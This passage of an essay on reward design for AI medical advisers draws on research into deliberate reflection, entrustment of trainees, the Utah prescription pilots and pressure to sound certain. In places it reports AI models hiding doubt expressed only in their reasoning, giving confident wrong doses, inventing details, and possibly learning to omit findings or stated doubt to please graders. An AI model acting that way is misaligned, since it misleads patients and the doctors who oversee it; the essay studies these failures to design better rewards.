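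Only one of these trials also measured confidence. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, showed 61 final-year students in Brazil 12 images of skin conditions. After giving a first diagnosis for an image, about half spent three and a half minutes on a version of the procedure, while the others spent the time on a word puzzle. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence in it.

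The students who reflected got 49.7% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% for the puzzle group. But they were already 5.5 percentage points ahead before reflecting, perhaps because the researchers assigned whole groups of students by clinical rotation rather than assigning individuals at random. Their score rose 3.8 points after they reflected, less than half an image out of 12, while the puzzle group's fell 2.1 points.

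| | Reflection: right | Reflection: confidence | Puzzle: right | Puzzle: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six easier images | 76.8% | 69.2% | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| Six harder images | 22.7% | 59.3% | 16.7% | 51.8% |

On the harder images, both groups were overconfident by more than 35 points. Students who wrote down the evidence against a diagnosis still doubted it far too little, even when most of their diagnoses were wrong. Costa Filho and colleagues had expected reflection to improve calibration but found no significant effect overall. An AI adviser's confidence may therefore be no more trustworthy after reflection, even if its answers become more accurate.

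Some trials found no gain in accuracy either. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* tested a short and a long version, and neither was more accurate than first impressions. The cases were hard for these students, so they may have lacked the knowledge that reflection needs. Ilgen and colleagues also found no benefit in a trial with almost 400 participants, who had to list three likely diagnoses before weighing the evidence for each. Mamede and Schmidt reply that this order gives participants little chance to think of a new diagnosis as they weigh the evidence. They may be right, but reflection would be hard to rely on if such a small change stops it from working.

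A simpler explanation for much of the benefit is that people look at the case twice. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge a study in which going through the case again improved diagnoses as much as the full procedure did. Telling people to take care does not seem to work. In three trials, researchers told some participants to be careful and thorough and others to go as fast as they could, and found no difference in accuracy. Extra effort seems to help only once people have a first diagnosis to check.

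Practising reflection may help students later. In one trial, fourth-year students who had reflected on cases of chest pain and jaundice did worse on an immediate test than students who had used other methods, but better on new cases a week later. They probably improved by learning more about those diseases, since there is little evidence that they picked up a general habit of reflecting. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents who had learned deliberate reflection did not reason differently or more accurately on later cases.

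Reviews are fairly favourable to deliberate reflection, though the evidence is thin. In an earlier review, Mamede and Schmidt found that reflection helped when doctors had to test a first diagnosis against evidence from the case, but that studies of other forms of reflection contradicted each other. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Prakash and colleagues found only 23 studies with adequate controls, but judged deliberate reflection one of the few approaches that work. *Teaching and learning clinical reasoning skill in undergraduate medical students*, which covers 54 studies up to March 2024, reports that many did not deal properly with confounding factors. Most trials of deliberate reflection also come from Mamede and Schmidt's research programme, and nearly all used written cases that contained every fact needed for the diagnosis.

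### Missing knowledge or biased thinking

Whether reflection can prevent an error depends on why the error happened. Many authors blame cognitive biases, such as settling on a diagnosis too early or favouring one that comes easily to mind. On this view, slow analysis corrects the mistakes that quick intuition causes, so educators should teach doctors about biases and how to catch them.

Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that both quick and slow thinking produce errors, and that doctors make them because they lack access to the right knowledge. Trials of teaching support this view, since courses on cognitive bias have mostly failed to reduce diagnostic errors, even when residents learned to define the biases. Checklists of possible diagnoses seem to help, whereas checklists about the reasoning process have shown little effect.

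Defenders of the bias account point to reviews of real mistakes. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* cites an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals, which attributed only about 3% to gaps in knowledge and most of the rest to faulty reasoning. Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, argue that experiments distort the context in which doctors make diagnoses, so they analysed 30 real emergency cases. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, accepts that the evidence on bias training is mixed but thinks it leans towards a benefit across various outcome measures.

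Reviews of past mistakes are weak evidence, because the reviewers know how the case ended. Zwaan and colleagues gave experts in diagnostic error a set of cases in which two diagnoses were equally likely. The experts hardly agreed on which biases were present, and they found twice as many when they learned that the doctor had picked the wrong diagnosis, although the doctor's reasoning was identical. A benefit on "a variety of outcome measures" is also not necessarily a benefit to patients, since several studies of bias training only checked whether residents could recognise biases.

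Norman and colleagues have the better case on teaching. Their explanation of the errors is less convincing if "knowledge" means what a doctor has learned. The residents who read the Wikipedia page diagnosed the similar-looking diseases after reflecting, so they must have known enough to do so. Norman and colleagues could say that the page had blocked the residents' access to that knowledge, but then the disagreement is partly about what to call the same mistake.

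Distinguishing knowledge an AI adviser lacks from knowledge it failed to retrieve is useful for choosing a remedy. More reasoning is a reasonable remedy if the model corrects the error when it goes through the case again. If it repeats the error every time, it probably lacks the fact and should look it up or refer the case. Developers can tell these errors apart by running the same cases several times.

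### Knowing when to slow down

Doctors could not fill in a table of evidence for every patient, and the trials suggest that doing so for routine ones would waste time. The trials also required participants to reflect, whereas a doctor at work has to notice when a case needs reflection.

In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) studied how surgeons slow down during operations. They interviewed 28 surgeons and observed five, who may have been among the 28, for 147 hours over 29 operations.

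Experienced surgeons do much of an operation automatically but become more deliberate at critical moments. They may stop altogether or carry on while concentrating on a small difficulty. "Drifting", Moulton and Regehr's term for a surgeon's failure to make this shift when the situation calls for it, led to errors and near misses.

Surgeons plan some of these moments in advance. *Slowing down When You Should* (2010) gives the examples of tying off particular blood vessels near the thyroid and operating on a patient with an abnormal scan. Others are responses to surprises, such as a tumour that turns out to be stuck to surrounding tissue. These studies describe what surgeons do but did not measure whether surgeons who slow down more have better results.

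A developer could copy the planned moments quite easily by listing topics on which the AI adviser must always run extra checks, such as chest pain, children's doses and court deadlines. Surprises are harder to handle because the adviser needs some sign that a particular answer is doubtful.

Even a doctor who notices a doubt may not be able to resolve it. Monteiro and colleagues had residents diagnose cases quickly and then let them choose which to review. The residents had taken longer over the cases they got wrong and were more likely to review them, so they had some sense of where their errors were. But they changed their diagnosis in only 8% of the cases with errors. Most of those cases needed something other than more thought. If an AI adviser still has doubts after a second look, its reward should favour getting help over reasoning for longer.

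### Longer reasoning in language models

A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained to write out its working, often at length, before giving a final answer. This training makes models better at mathematics and science, but Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that it makes them worse at noticing when a question has no answer.

Researchers tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer as asked. Some had false premises or no known answer, and others left out an essential fact. For example, a user says a vet prescribed their dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. A model passed if it asked for the weight, explained what was missing or said that it didn't know. Another language model judged the responses and agreed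 with human judgements 88% of the time.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions, where the same training had made answers more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

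The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. In the prednisone example, a model might write that the weight is missing, assume a 20-kilogram dog, and tell the user to give 100 mg. If the dog weighs 5 kilograms, that is four times the prescribed dose. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Monteiro's residents also had some sign of trouble that did not change their answers.

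Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training makes models worse at abstaining. They tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, though not on questions with missing facts. It got worse after the last stage, which rewarded models for answering maths problems correctly and following checkable instructions. If every training question has an answer, a model is never rewarded for pointing out that a fact is missing. The Tülu 3 results are more direct evidence about rewards than the main comparison, because DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 learned to reason by imitating examples from other models.

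These models are now old, and reasoning does not always make a model answer every question. GPT-5-mini reasons before answering, but it often declined questions in Kalai and colleagues' comparison. A prompt describing when to abstain also helped the models in *AbstentionBench*, without making them decline many questions they should have answered. But longer reasoning does not always improve judgement, even in newer models. In Mehandru and colleagues' emergency cases, it did not bring GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 closer to the physicians.

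A second look may be more useful for testing a model's first answer than for improving it. Kalai and colleagues' check compares two answers to the same question. It raised every model's score when errors were penalized, and it did not require any model to argue for or against its first answer. *AbstentionBench* did not measure stated confidence, so its results do not show whether longer reasoning improves calibration.

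### Rewarding the decision or the reflection

A developer could reward an AI adviser for reflecting well, for deciding well, or for both. Suppose a grader gives the adviser's reply to the man with chest pain one mark for each of four parts of a reflection (evidence for a diagnosis, evidence against it, missing findings and alternatives) and four marks for the right advice. A reply that includes all four parts but tells him to rest would earn four marks, the same as a reply that contains no reflection but tells him to call an ambulance.

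Giving more marks for the advice would separate those two replies, but the adviser would still earn marks for lists that changed nothing, like those of the law students who kept a one-sided view of a fair settlement. In *Effects of reflection-through-action on collaborative clinical reasoning skills*, instructors led teams of dental students through structured pauses in a simulated emergency. The teams then linked their plans to their actions more often, which a grader looking for signs of good reasoning would have recorded as an improvement, but they did no better on the usual measures of learning.

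Rewarding the final decision without constraining the model's reasoning is safer. Training can then keep whatever reasoning leads to better decisions. For this to work, asking a question, declining and referring must all count as decisions, and each must be the right one in some training cases. Otherwise the developer will repeat the mistake that *AbstentionBench* identifies. The grader should also check that the message to the user includes any doubt that matters, because a patient can't benefit from a warning that appears only in the model's reasoning.

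The main argument for marking the reasoning is that a model can reach the right decision for bad reasons, as the models that took the Spanish residency examination often did. A developer can partly address this by deducting marks for false statements in the final message. Unlike marks for completeness, these deductions don't reward longer reflections.

Deliberate reflection may be more useful as teaching material than as a reward. Mamede and Schmidt report that students learned more from a table an expert had filled in than from reflecting without help. Developers could likewise train a model on expert examples before rewarding its decisions. In a written case, a finding that the text doesn't mention is usually absent, but the man with chest pain may be short of breath and not have thought to say so. In examples for an AI adviser, the list of "expected but absent" findings should therefore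 become a list of things to ask about, provided that the questions don't delay the ambulance.

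## Supervised practice and the decision to grant more independence

A written case can test what a trainee decides when given all the facts. A senior doctor on a ward can also see whether the trainee notices trouble without being told and calls for help in time. The senior doctor then has to decide how much to leave to the trainee on the next shift, a decision medical educators call *entrustment*. AI developers make a similar decision when they choose which tasks a model may do without a doctor checking.

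### One task at five levels

Supervisors decide how much independence to grant for each task separately. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) describes an *entrustable professional activity* as a unit of clinical work that a qualified person can do alone and a supervisor can observe. The education researcher Olle ten Cate introduced the idea in 2005 in response to concerns about assessing trainees against lists of competencies. Instead of giving a grade, the supervisor decides how closely to watch the trainee next time. The table shows the five possible levels of supervision for taking a patient's history.

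| Level | What the trainee does |
|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Watches a senior doctor question the patient |
| 2. Direct supervision | Questions the patient with the senior in the room |
| 3. Indirect supervision | Sees the patient alone, then the senior checks the findings |
| 4. Independence | Acts on the history and calls the senior only if she needs help |
| 5. Supervise others | Watches a student take a history and corrects it |

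The scale for radiation technologists in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* splits level 3 into three steps. The supervisor first checks every item, then only the key items, and finally the key items only when necessary. German medical students should reach level 3 or 4 on core tasks by the end of their final year, according to *Entrustable Professional Activities in final year undergraduate medical training*.

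The right level of supervision also depends on the patient. To adapt an example from Holzhausen and colleagues, a supervisor might let a student see a 29-year-old woman with a cough alone, but want to be in the room for a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain. Supervisors in *Bridging the gap* described an approach between levels 2 and 3, in which first-year doctors see patients alone after the supervisor has told them what to ask. A developer does something similar by listing the essential questions about chest pain in an AI adviser's prompt.

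Level 5 has its own risks. *Entrustment of student supervision to GP trainees* cites the argument that bad teaching may do more harm than a clinical error, because wrong facts can spread to future doctors. A developer who uses one model to grade another's answers effectively puts the grader at level 5, and the grader's mistakes can spread through training in the same way.

### What supervisors look for

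Clinical supervisors consider more than skill when they decide whom to trust. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) reviews ten studies of these decisions and groups what supervisors look for into five qualities. The last column of the table lists possible ways for a developer to test an AI adviser for each quality.

| Quality | In a trainee | Possible test for an AI adviser |
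|---|---|---|
| Agency | Acts without prompting, and calls before a problem becomes an emergency | Does it ask for missing facts early? |
| Reliability | Is conscientious and consistent | Does it give the same advice when a case is reworded? |
| Integrity | Reports truthfully, admits mistakes and puts patients first | Does its summary match the conversation, including what it forgot to ask? |
| Capability | Can do this task, including unusual versions of it | How accurate is it on new cases? |
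| Humility | Recognises limits, asks for help and accepts feedback | Does it raise the cases that need a doctor? |

In an earlier study that ten Cate and Chen draw on, Kennedy and colleagues (2008) observed clinical teams and interviewed supervisors. They found that supervisors' trust in trainees depended on four things: knowledge and skill, awareness of one's limits, conscientiousness and truthfulness. One clinician trusted a trainee because he came for help whenever he didn't know something. Awareness of limits and truthfulness matter together because a supervisor who isn't in the room depends on the trainee both to notice a problem and to report it accurately.

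These studies, based mostly on interviews, show what supervisors value, but not whether trainees with these qualities make fewer mistakes. ten Cate and Chen also chose the studies themselves, and ten Cate had worked on some of them. They prefer that supervisors make an overall judgement with the five qualities in mind, and advise against turning the qualities into a rating form, because raters who don't fully understand them may misuse the form. A developer could follow this advice by asking reviewers only how much supervision the adviser needs on a task, and using the tests in the table to find out why it needs that much.

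### Agreement and prediction

ten Cate and Chen cite research in which supervisors' assessments became more reliable when the question was whether they would entrust the trainee with the task. This is plausible, since supervisors make that decision every day and rarely think in terms of marks out of five. But *Ward rounds in internal medicine* acknowledges that there is no gold standard for when to entrust a task, and that its own checklist cannot draw clear lines between the five levels.

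The levels correspond to skill ratings. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, students whom supervisors trusted to work under indirect supervision were mostly rated around "competent", and those trusted to work without supervision were mostly rated around "advanced". Every student at level 1 for history-taking and physical examination was rated "developing". The match was closer for tasks that students practised often. However, supervisors appear to have given both ratings, so the match may only show that they were consistent with themselves.

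A supervisor's decision can also reflect things other than the trainee. Holzhausen and colleagues note that a supervisor may give an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because nobody else is around, or hold back a capable one because earlier decisions turned out badly. Some people are also more trusting than others. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* distinguishes scales that record how much help the supervisor gave from scales that state what the trainee may do next. The amount of help is easier to verify, but it would overstate the ability of a trainee who got little help because the supervisor was busy.

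Whether entrustment decisions predict later performance is hard to test because the decisions change what the supervisor sees. A supervisor who trusts a trainee stops watching and may then hear only about mistakes that cause trouble, while a trainee whom nobody trusts has no chance to prove the supervisor wrong. Developers can avoid both problems by letting an AI adviser work independently on simulated patients and reviewing everything it does.

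### Supervised practice in law

Lawyers also train under supervision, but the formal sign-off may certify very little. Aspiring solicitors in England and Wales normally need two years of qualifying work experience, which can include work in a law clinic. A solicitor or a firm's compliance officer confirms only that this experience gave them the opportunity to develop the required competences. The Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE) tests whether they did develop them. In most of Canada, graduates complete a period of articling under a lawyer known as their principal.

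American law schools run clinics in which students advise real clients under a supervising lawyer. The supervisor may read a student's draft letter, correct it, and decide whether the student can handle the next client meeting alone. This judgment is close to an entrustment decision. An AI developer could learn far more from the supervisor's corrections than from a certificate of time served, because a reward based on the certificate would give the same score to everyone who finished.

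### Proposals for entrusting tasks to AI

*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues) proposes applying entrustment to AI tools that medical schools use, for example to screen applications or check feedback quality. Educators would judge a tool's ability, integrity (honesty and transparency) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles) for a given task, then choose how large a role it should have. Judging a model's benevolence would be difficult, but deciding what it may do on one task is easier than deciding whether it is trustworthy in general.

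Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels of independence for AI in clinics:

- Monitoring: the AI flags possible problems and takes no clinical action.
- Recommendation: it suggests what to do, and a person reviews its output.
- Limited action: it acts within defined boundaries under continued supervision.

The AI would gain more independence only after accumulating evidence of safe and stable behaviour. Zabolotnii and colleagues also want stronger models to check doubtful cases before they reach a person, because too many false alarms overload human reviewers. This would save time, but a case that the first model wrongly classifies as safe might never reach the stronger one.

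### Google's test of a supervised AI adviser

Google has tested an AI system, g-AMIE, that works at roughly level 3. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which interviews patients by text but leaves diagnosis and advice to a doctor. One part asks the questions, another screens each message for personal medical advice, and a third writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient. A supervising doctor reads the notes and can check the full conversation. The doctor then either sends the message, edited if necessary, or arranges a follow-up consultation.

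Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. An early-career doctor and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant also handled each scenario under the same restriction. The supervising doctors did not know whether an AI or a person had done each interview.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no personal medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
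| Top diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor accepted the message, often after editing | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working. Doctors in particular are used to giving advice as they go. The experiment also used invented cases, and Google's parent company funded it.

The results for the supervisors matter more for reward design. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. In 43.3% of scenarios, independent doctors thought the supervisor had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately. The supervisors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added urgent steps. But they shortened its notes and sometimes deleted its reasons for a diagnosis.

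Rewarding g-AMIE for drafts that supervisors leave unchanged would train it to avoid invented details, but also to leave out its reasoning and, in some cases, to give a worse diagnosis. Supervisors' edits would be more useful if independent doctors first judged which ones were improvements.

Even the rule against personal advice was hard to apply consistently. Three raters who checked 1,309 messages from earlier AI conversations agreed only 80% of the time on whether a message contained such advice. Vedadi and colleagues count tailored referrals as advice, so on a strict reading, g-AMIE could not tell the man with chest pain to call an ambulance until a doctor had read its notes. An AI adviser that works this way needs an exception for emergencies.

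Supervising g-AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study, but the doctors still had to review every patient.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor reviewing every case. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, the pilot with the company Doctronic initially covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system can renew drugs in that class by itself. It should still pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

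TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and the doctors thought 69% of those escalations were appropriate. The table shows these figures per 1,000 requests.

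| | Doctor wanted escalation or more information | Doctor saw no need for it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65 | 655 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 258 | 742 | 1,000 |

By the doctors' judgement, the AI caught about 75% of the cases that needed more attention (193 of 258). The higher 91% agreement rate doesn't show how many such cases there were. Nobody knows how many of the 65 missed cases would have led to harm, and a missing laboratory result may often be unimportant. The doctors also reviewed the AI's recommendations using information the AI had gathered. They may have tended to accept its recommendations, and they could easily have missed problems it never asked about.

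Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The lower agreement on renewals is a good reason to grant independence task by task.

Reviewing 250 renewals can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake in one of every 500 renewals on average, there would be a 61% chance of finding none in the first 250. Reviewing 250 renewals in each drug class is more informative than reviewing 250 across all drugs, because a system that handles blood-pressure tablets well may still miss that a thyroid patient needs a blood test.

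Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived state rules to allow the pilot and that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board asked for a suspension, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. Officials replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors reviewed every recommendation. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that by November the state had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from its list. It is unclear whether the AI has begun to renew any class of drugs without prior review.

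Utah has since approved three more pilots with similar phases. Nolla Health's system prescribes acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent, the next 400 patients' in weekly batches after they are sent, and at least 10% each month from then on. August AI's system will refill existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that prescribers will at first check refills before patients get them and later only afterwards. August AI needs regulators' written approval before it reduces oversight. This requirement is closer to an entrustment decision than an automatic change after 250 cases, because someone has to look at the results and agree.

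### Turning a supervisor's judgement into a reward

A developer could use supervisors to train an AI adviser to raise the right cases. Suppose the adviser answers messages from patients and can either handle a message itself or raise it with a doctor. The developer could build a reward as follows:

1. Draw a sample of past messages, including ones that nobody raised at the time.
2. Ask two doctors to decide independently whether each message needs a doctor, without seeing the adviser's response. A third doctor settles disagreements.
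3. Give the adviser credit for raising a message that needs a doctor.
4. Subtract a cost for each minute that a doctor would spend reviewing a raised message.

The doctors should not see the adviser's response because a confident recommendation might sway them, as may have happened in Utah. They need to judge the case only once, because a program can use their verdict to score any number of responses to it.

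Suppose catching a message that needs a doctor is worth 100 minutes of a doctor's time, and reviewing a raised message takes 5 minutes. If each minute counts as one point, the adviser earns 95 points for raising a message that needs a doctor, loses 5 for raising one that doesn't, and gets 0 for handling a message itself. It should raise a message when the chance that it needs a doctor is above 5%. The review time works like the harm of a needless referral in the cancer example, so a 10-minute review would raise the threshold to 10%.

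When deducting points for a doctor's review time, the developer should use a standard time for each type of case, not the time the doctor actually takes. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer, but independent raters preferred its notes. Deducting points for actual minutes would encourage the adviser to write shorter notes that doctors approve quickly, even if the notes leave out something important. In one scenario, g-AMIE's notes left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, which made gallbladder inflammation seem less likely. A doctor who relied on those notes might have finished sooner and missed the diagnosis. A grader should therefore compare the notes with the conversation and deduct points for false statements and important omissions.

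The table estimates the doctors' workload for 2,000 messages, if the first two doctors disagree on 20% of them.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two doctors judge every message | 2,000 × 2 × 3 minutes | 200 |
| A third doctor settles disagreements | 400 × 3 minutes | 20 |
| Total for judging the messages | | 220 |
| For comparison: a doctor scores eight responses to each message | 16,000 × 2 minutes | 533 |

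The developer can reuse the 220 hours of judgements throughout training. Scoring individual responses would take the doctors 533 hours for one pass through the messages, and they would have to repeat the work on each pass because the adviser would write new responses. A practical compromise is to use the doctors' judgements to score whether the adviser raises a message, have a model grade the adviser's notes, and ask doctors to check a sample of those grades.

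Ratings from live supervision are another possible source of rewards. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a health chatbot whose every reply a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. The practitioner can also edit replies or take over the conversation. This produces many ratings and protects patients while they are collected, but the number of available doctors limits how many patients can use Mo.

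### Separate reviews for training and deployment

Deciding whether to deploy an AI adviser requires a separate review, with new cases and preferably different doctors. The doctors whose judgements trained the adviser would probably overrate it, because it will have learned their habits.

Training and deployment review also require different things from a reviewer. Suppose a strict doctor scores every response three points lower than a colleague would. The strictness cancels out in training that compares responses to the same message, but it could decide the result of a deployment review with a pass mark. The developer therefore needs reviewers who agree on what is safe enough, as well as on which response is better.

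Human supervisors face a similar conflict. Holzhausen and colleagues note that uncertainty about whether a supervisor is a coach, an advocate or an evaluator can affect trust. Vedadi and colleagues cite recommendations to keep educational support separate from evaluation. A trainee may hide doubts from someone who will decide her future. Developers can easily separate the roles by keeping the deployment cases and their results out of training.

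A deployment decision should state the task, the level of supervision and the version of the model. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has warned that vendors may make significant changes to a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny, TechTarget reports. A hospital might let an AI adviser renew blood-pressure tablets with monthly spot checks but have a doctor read its advice on a child's dose before the parents see it. If the developer then retrains the model to be less cautious about renewals, the hospital should test both tasks again, because the change could also affect the model's advice on children's doses.

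## Pressure on students to sound certain

Students can learn to hide their doubts even on a course that tells them to share them. According to *A Philosophical Approach to Addressing Uncertainty*, much of the teaching about uncertainty encourages medical trainees to acknowledge and accept it. But students also learn from the conduct and incentives around them, and educators call these lessons the *hidden curriculum*.

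Suppose the first-year doctor attends a seminar like that on Monday. On Tuesday's ward round, a consultant asks her in front of the team what is causing a patient's chest pain. He sighs when she says she isn't sure and nods when a colleague names a diagnosis. She will probably remember the sigh longer than the seminar. An AI adviser can receive similarly mixed training if one of its rewards favours honest doubt and all the others favour a confident answer.

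### Whether medical schools teach doubt or certainty

The sociologist Renée Fox observed medical students at Cornell University from 1953 to 1958 and published an essay about them, "Training for Uncertainty", in 1957. In *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty*, Fox (1980) recalls finding that students' doubts came from gaps in their own learning, gaps in medical knowledge, and not being able to tell which they were facing. One student described the problem as not knowing whether a failure was "your fault" or "the fault of the field".

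An AI adviser should respond differently to each.

| Source of the doubt | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser lacks knowledge that others have | It does not know whether a normal oxygen level rules out a clot | Look it up or refer |
| Nobody knows | An autopsy has found no definite cause of death | Say that nobody knows |
| The adviser cannot tell which | It cannot explain a patient's symptoms, but a specialist might | Refer, and say that there may be no answer |

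A reward that gives the same credit for every "I don't know" will not teach a model these differences.

By Fox's account, the students gradually accepted uncertainty as part of medicine, got better at separating their own limits from those of the field, and became more candid. But with patients, they became more likely to feel and display enough "certitude" to make decisions and offer reassurance. They often joked about uncertainty, which Fox took as a sign that it still caused them stress.

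Atkinson (1984), in *Training for certainty*, argued that sociologists, and Fox in particular, had overemphasized training for uncertainty, and he offered the phrase "training for certainty" as a corrective. He concluded that certainty and uncertainty are two attitudes that a person may hold at the same time, so he did not deny that students have doubts.

The two differ less than their titles suggest, and mainly in emphasis, because Fox also saw students learn to display certainty. Her evidence came from one American school in the 1950s, and after later research in Zaire she decided that her studies of uncertainty had been culture-bound. Such observation can show that both attitudes exist, but not which one earns students better marks.

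Atkinson's point that the attitudes can coexist is useful for reward design. If an AI adviser firmly tells the man with chest pain to call an ambulance but leaves the cause open, a grader who gives a single mark for confidence, or for humility, would penalize half of the message. Grading the advice and the stated cause separately avoids this.

Harvard Medical School's *Into the Unknown* reports that one teacher, Schwartzstein, now asks trainees for a hypothesis instead of a diagnosis, because "diagnosis" suggests a certainty that is not always warranted. Trainees can then more easily answer with several possibilities. But they will still notice if he seems more impressed by a confident hypothesis than a tentative one.

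### What students say about admitting doubt

Surveys do not show a clear trend in medical students' tolerance of uncertainty as they progress through school. *Medical Student Experiences of Uncertainty Tolerance Moderators* (2022) cites studies in which more advanced students were less tolerant than beginners, more tolerant, or about the same. If medical schools mainly taught certainty, students might become less tolerant as they progressed.

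The researchers therefore asked 41 students in the clinical years of an Australian medical school what made uncertainty easier or harder to handle. During 2020, the students wrote or recorded 230 diary entries and took part in 40 individual or group interviews.

Teachers helped when they were open about their own mistakes. A surgical registrar (a doctor in specialist training) asked one student why he was not cutting in a particular place, and she said she didn't know. He told her that he had once cut an artery there. She found this generous, and it reassured her that other people don't know everything either.

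Students also described teachers who humiliated learners, singled people out from a group to answer questions, or were too busy to supervise. These complaints were mostly about senior doctors. Some students felt like such a burden on their clinical team that they kept their uncertainties to themselves.

Rank could make students doubt themselves even when they had noticed a real mistake. One final-year student watched a registrar call a patient by a name that did not match the list, then tell the patient that he had several clots in his lungs. The registrar seemed so confident that the student wondered whether the list was wrong. The registrar realised only at the end that he was talking to the wrong patient. His confident manner suppressed the student's justified doubt, and a confidently worded recommendation from an AI adviser could have the same effect on a junior doctor.

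Some students said assessments gave them structure when they were unsure what to learn, while others said the objective format made it harder to engage with the uncertainties of real patients. A final-year student with no upcoming examinations wrote that she now embraced ambiguous situations more because she was no longer learning just for an assessment.

These accounts come from volunteers during a pandemic, and they cannot show whether supervisors give lower ratings to students who admit doubt. The supervisors whom Kennedy and colleagues interviewed, however, said they trusted trainees who knew their limits and asked for help. Both accounts could be true. A supervisor may value a private request for help but be unimpressed by "I'm not sure" in a case presentation, or students may overestimate how harshly supervisors will judge them for admitting doubt, and hide it as a result.

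A developer can check whether a grader penalizes stated doubt by having it compare two versions of a reply that give the same facts and advice, only one of which states the doubt. When the doubt is justified, the grader should prefer the version that states it. If it prefers the other one, training will teach the model to leave doubts out, even if the developer told the grader to reward honesty. Medical schools could run the same test by showing supervisors two recordings of a case presentation.

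### Ambiguity on paper and certainty in court

Law students get marks for finding ambiguity. Stark and Milyavsky quote a leading American guide to law school exams, *Getting to Maybe*, which tells students that the key to doing well is learning to search out and exploit ambiguity. They also recall a law school dean who told students on their first day to "revel in the ambiguity".

Law examinations give marks for noticing ambiguity in the law or the facts. A student who writes that a statute could mean two things, and argues both, will do well. One who writes "I have never understood this area and would ask a colleague" probably won't, although a client may need to hear that from a lawyer. In Fox's terms, the examinations reward students for noticing the limits of the field but not their own. A developer who trained an AI adviser on them could get a model that is good at reporting that courts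 disagree but bad at indicating that it may have the wrong statute.

Classroom teaching could reduce or increase the pressure to sound certain. Teachers in American law schools commonly pick out a student and question them about a case in front of the class. A good teacher can use this to show a confident student that the rule is less clear than it looked. But the questioning can also teach students that any fluent answer is less embarrassing than none. The Australian medical students said being singled out made uncertainty harder to handle, and law students may well feel the same.

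In moot courts, students argue an invented appeal before judges. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students after competitions at four American law schools. The competitions assigned sides at random, yet the students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had argued. Practising lawyers, by contrast, often choose their clients, so they may take a case because they already believe in it.

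The bias does not seem to have helped the students. Legal writing instructors tended to rate the overconfident ones as worse advocates. These students may have failed to prepare for good arguments on the other side, or weaker students may have been more overconfident to begin with. Either way, better marks for overconfident students are unlikely to explain the bias.
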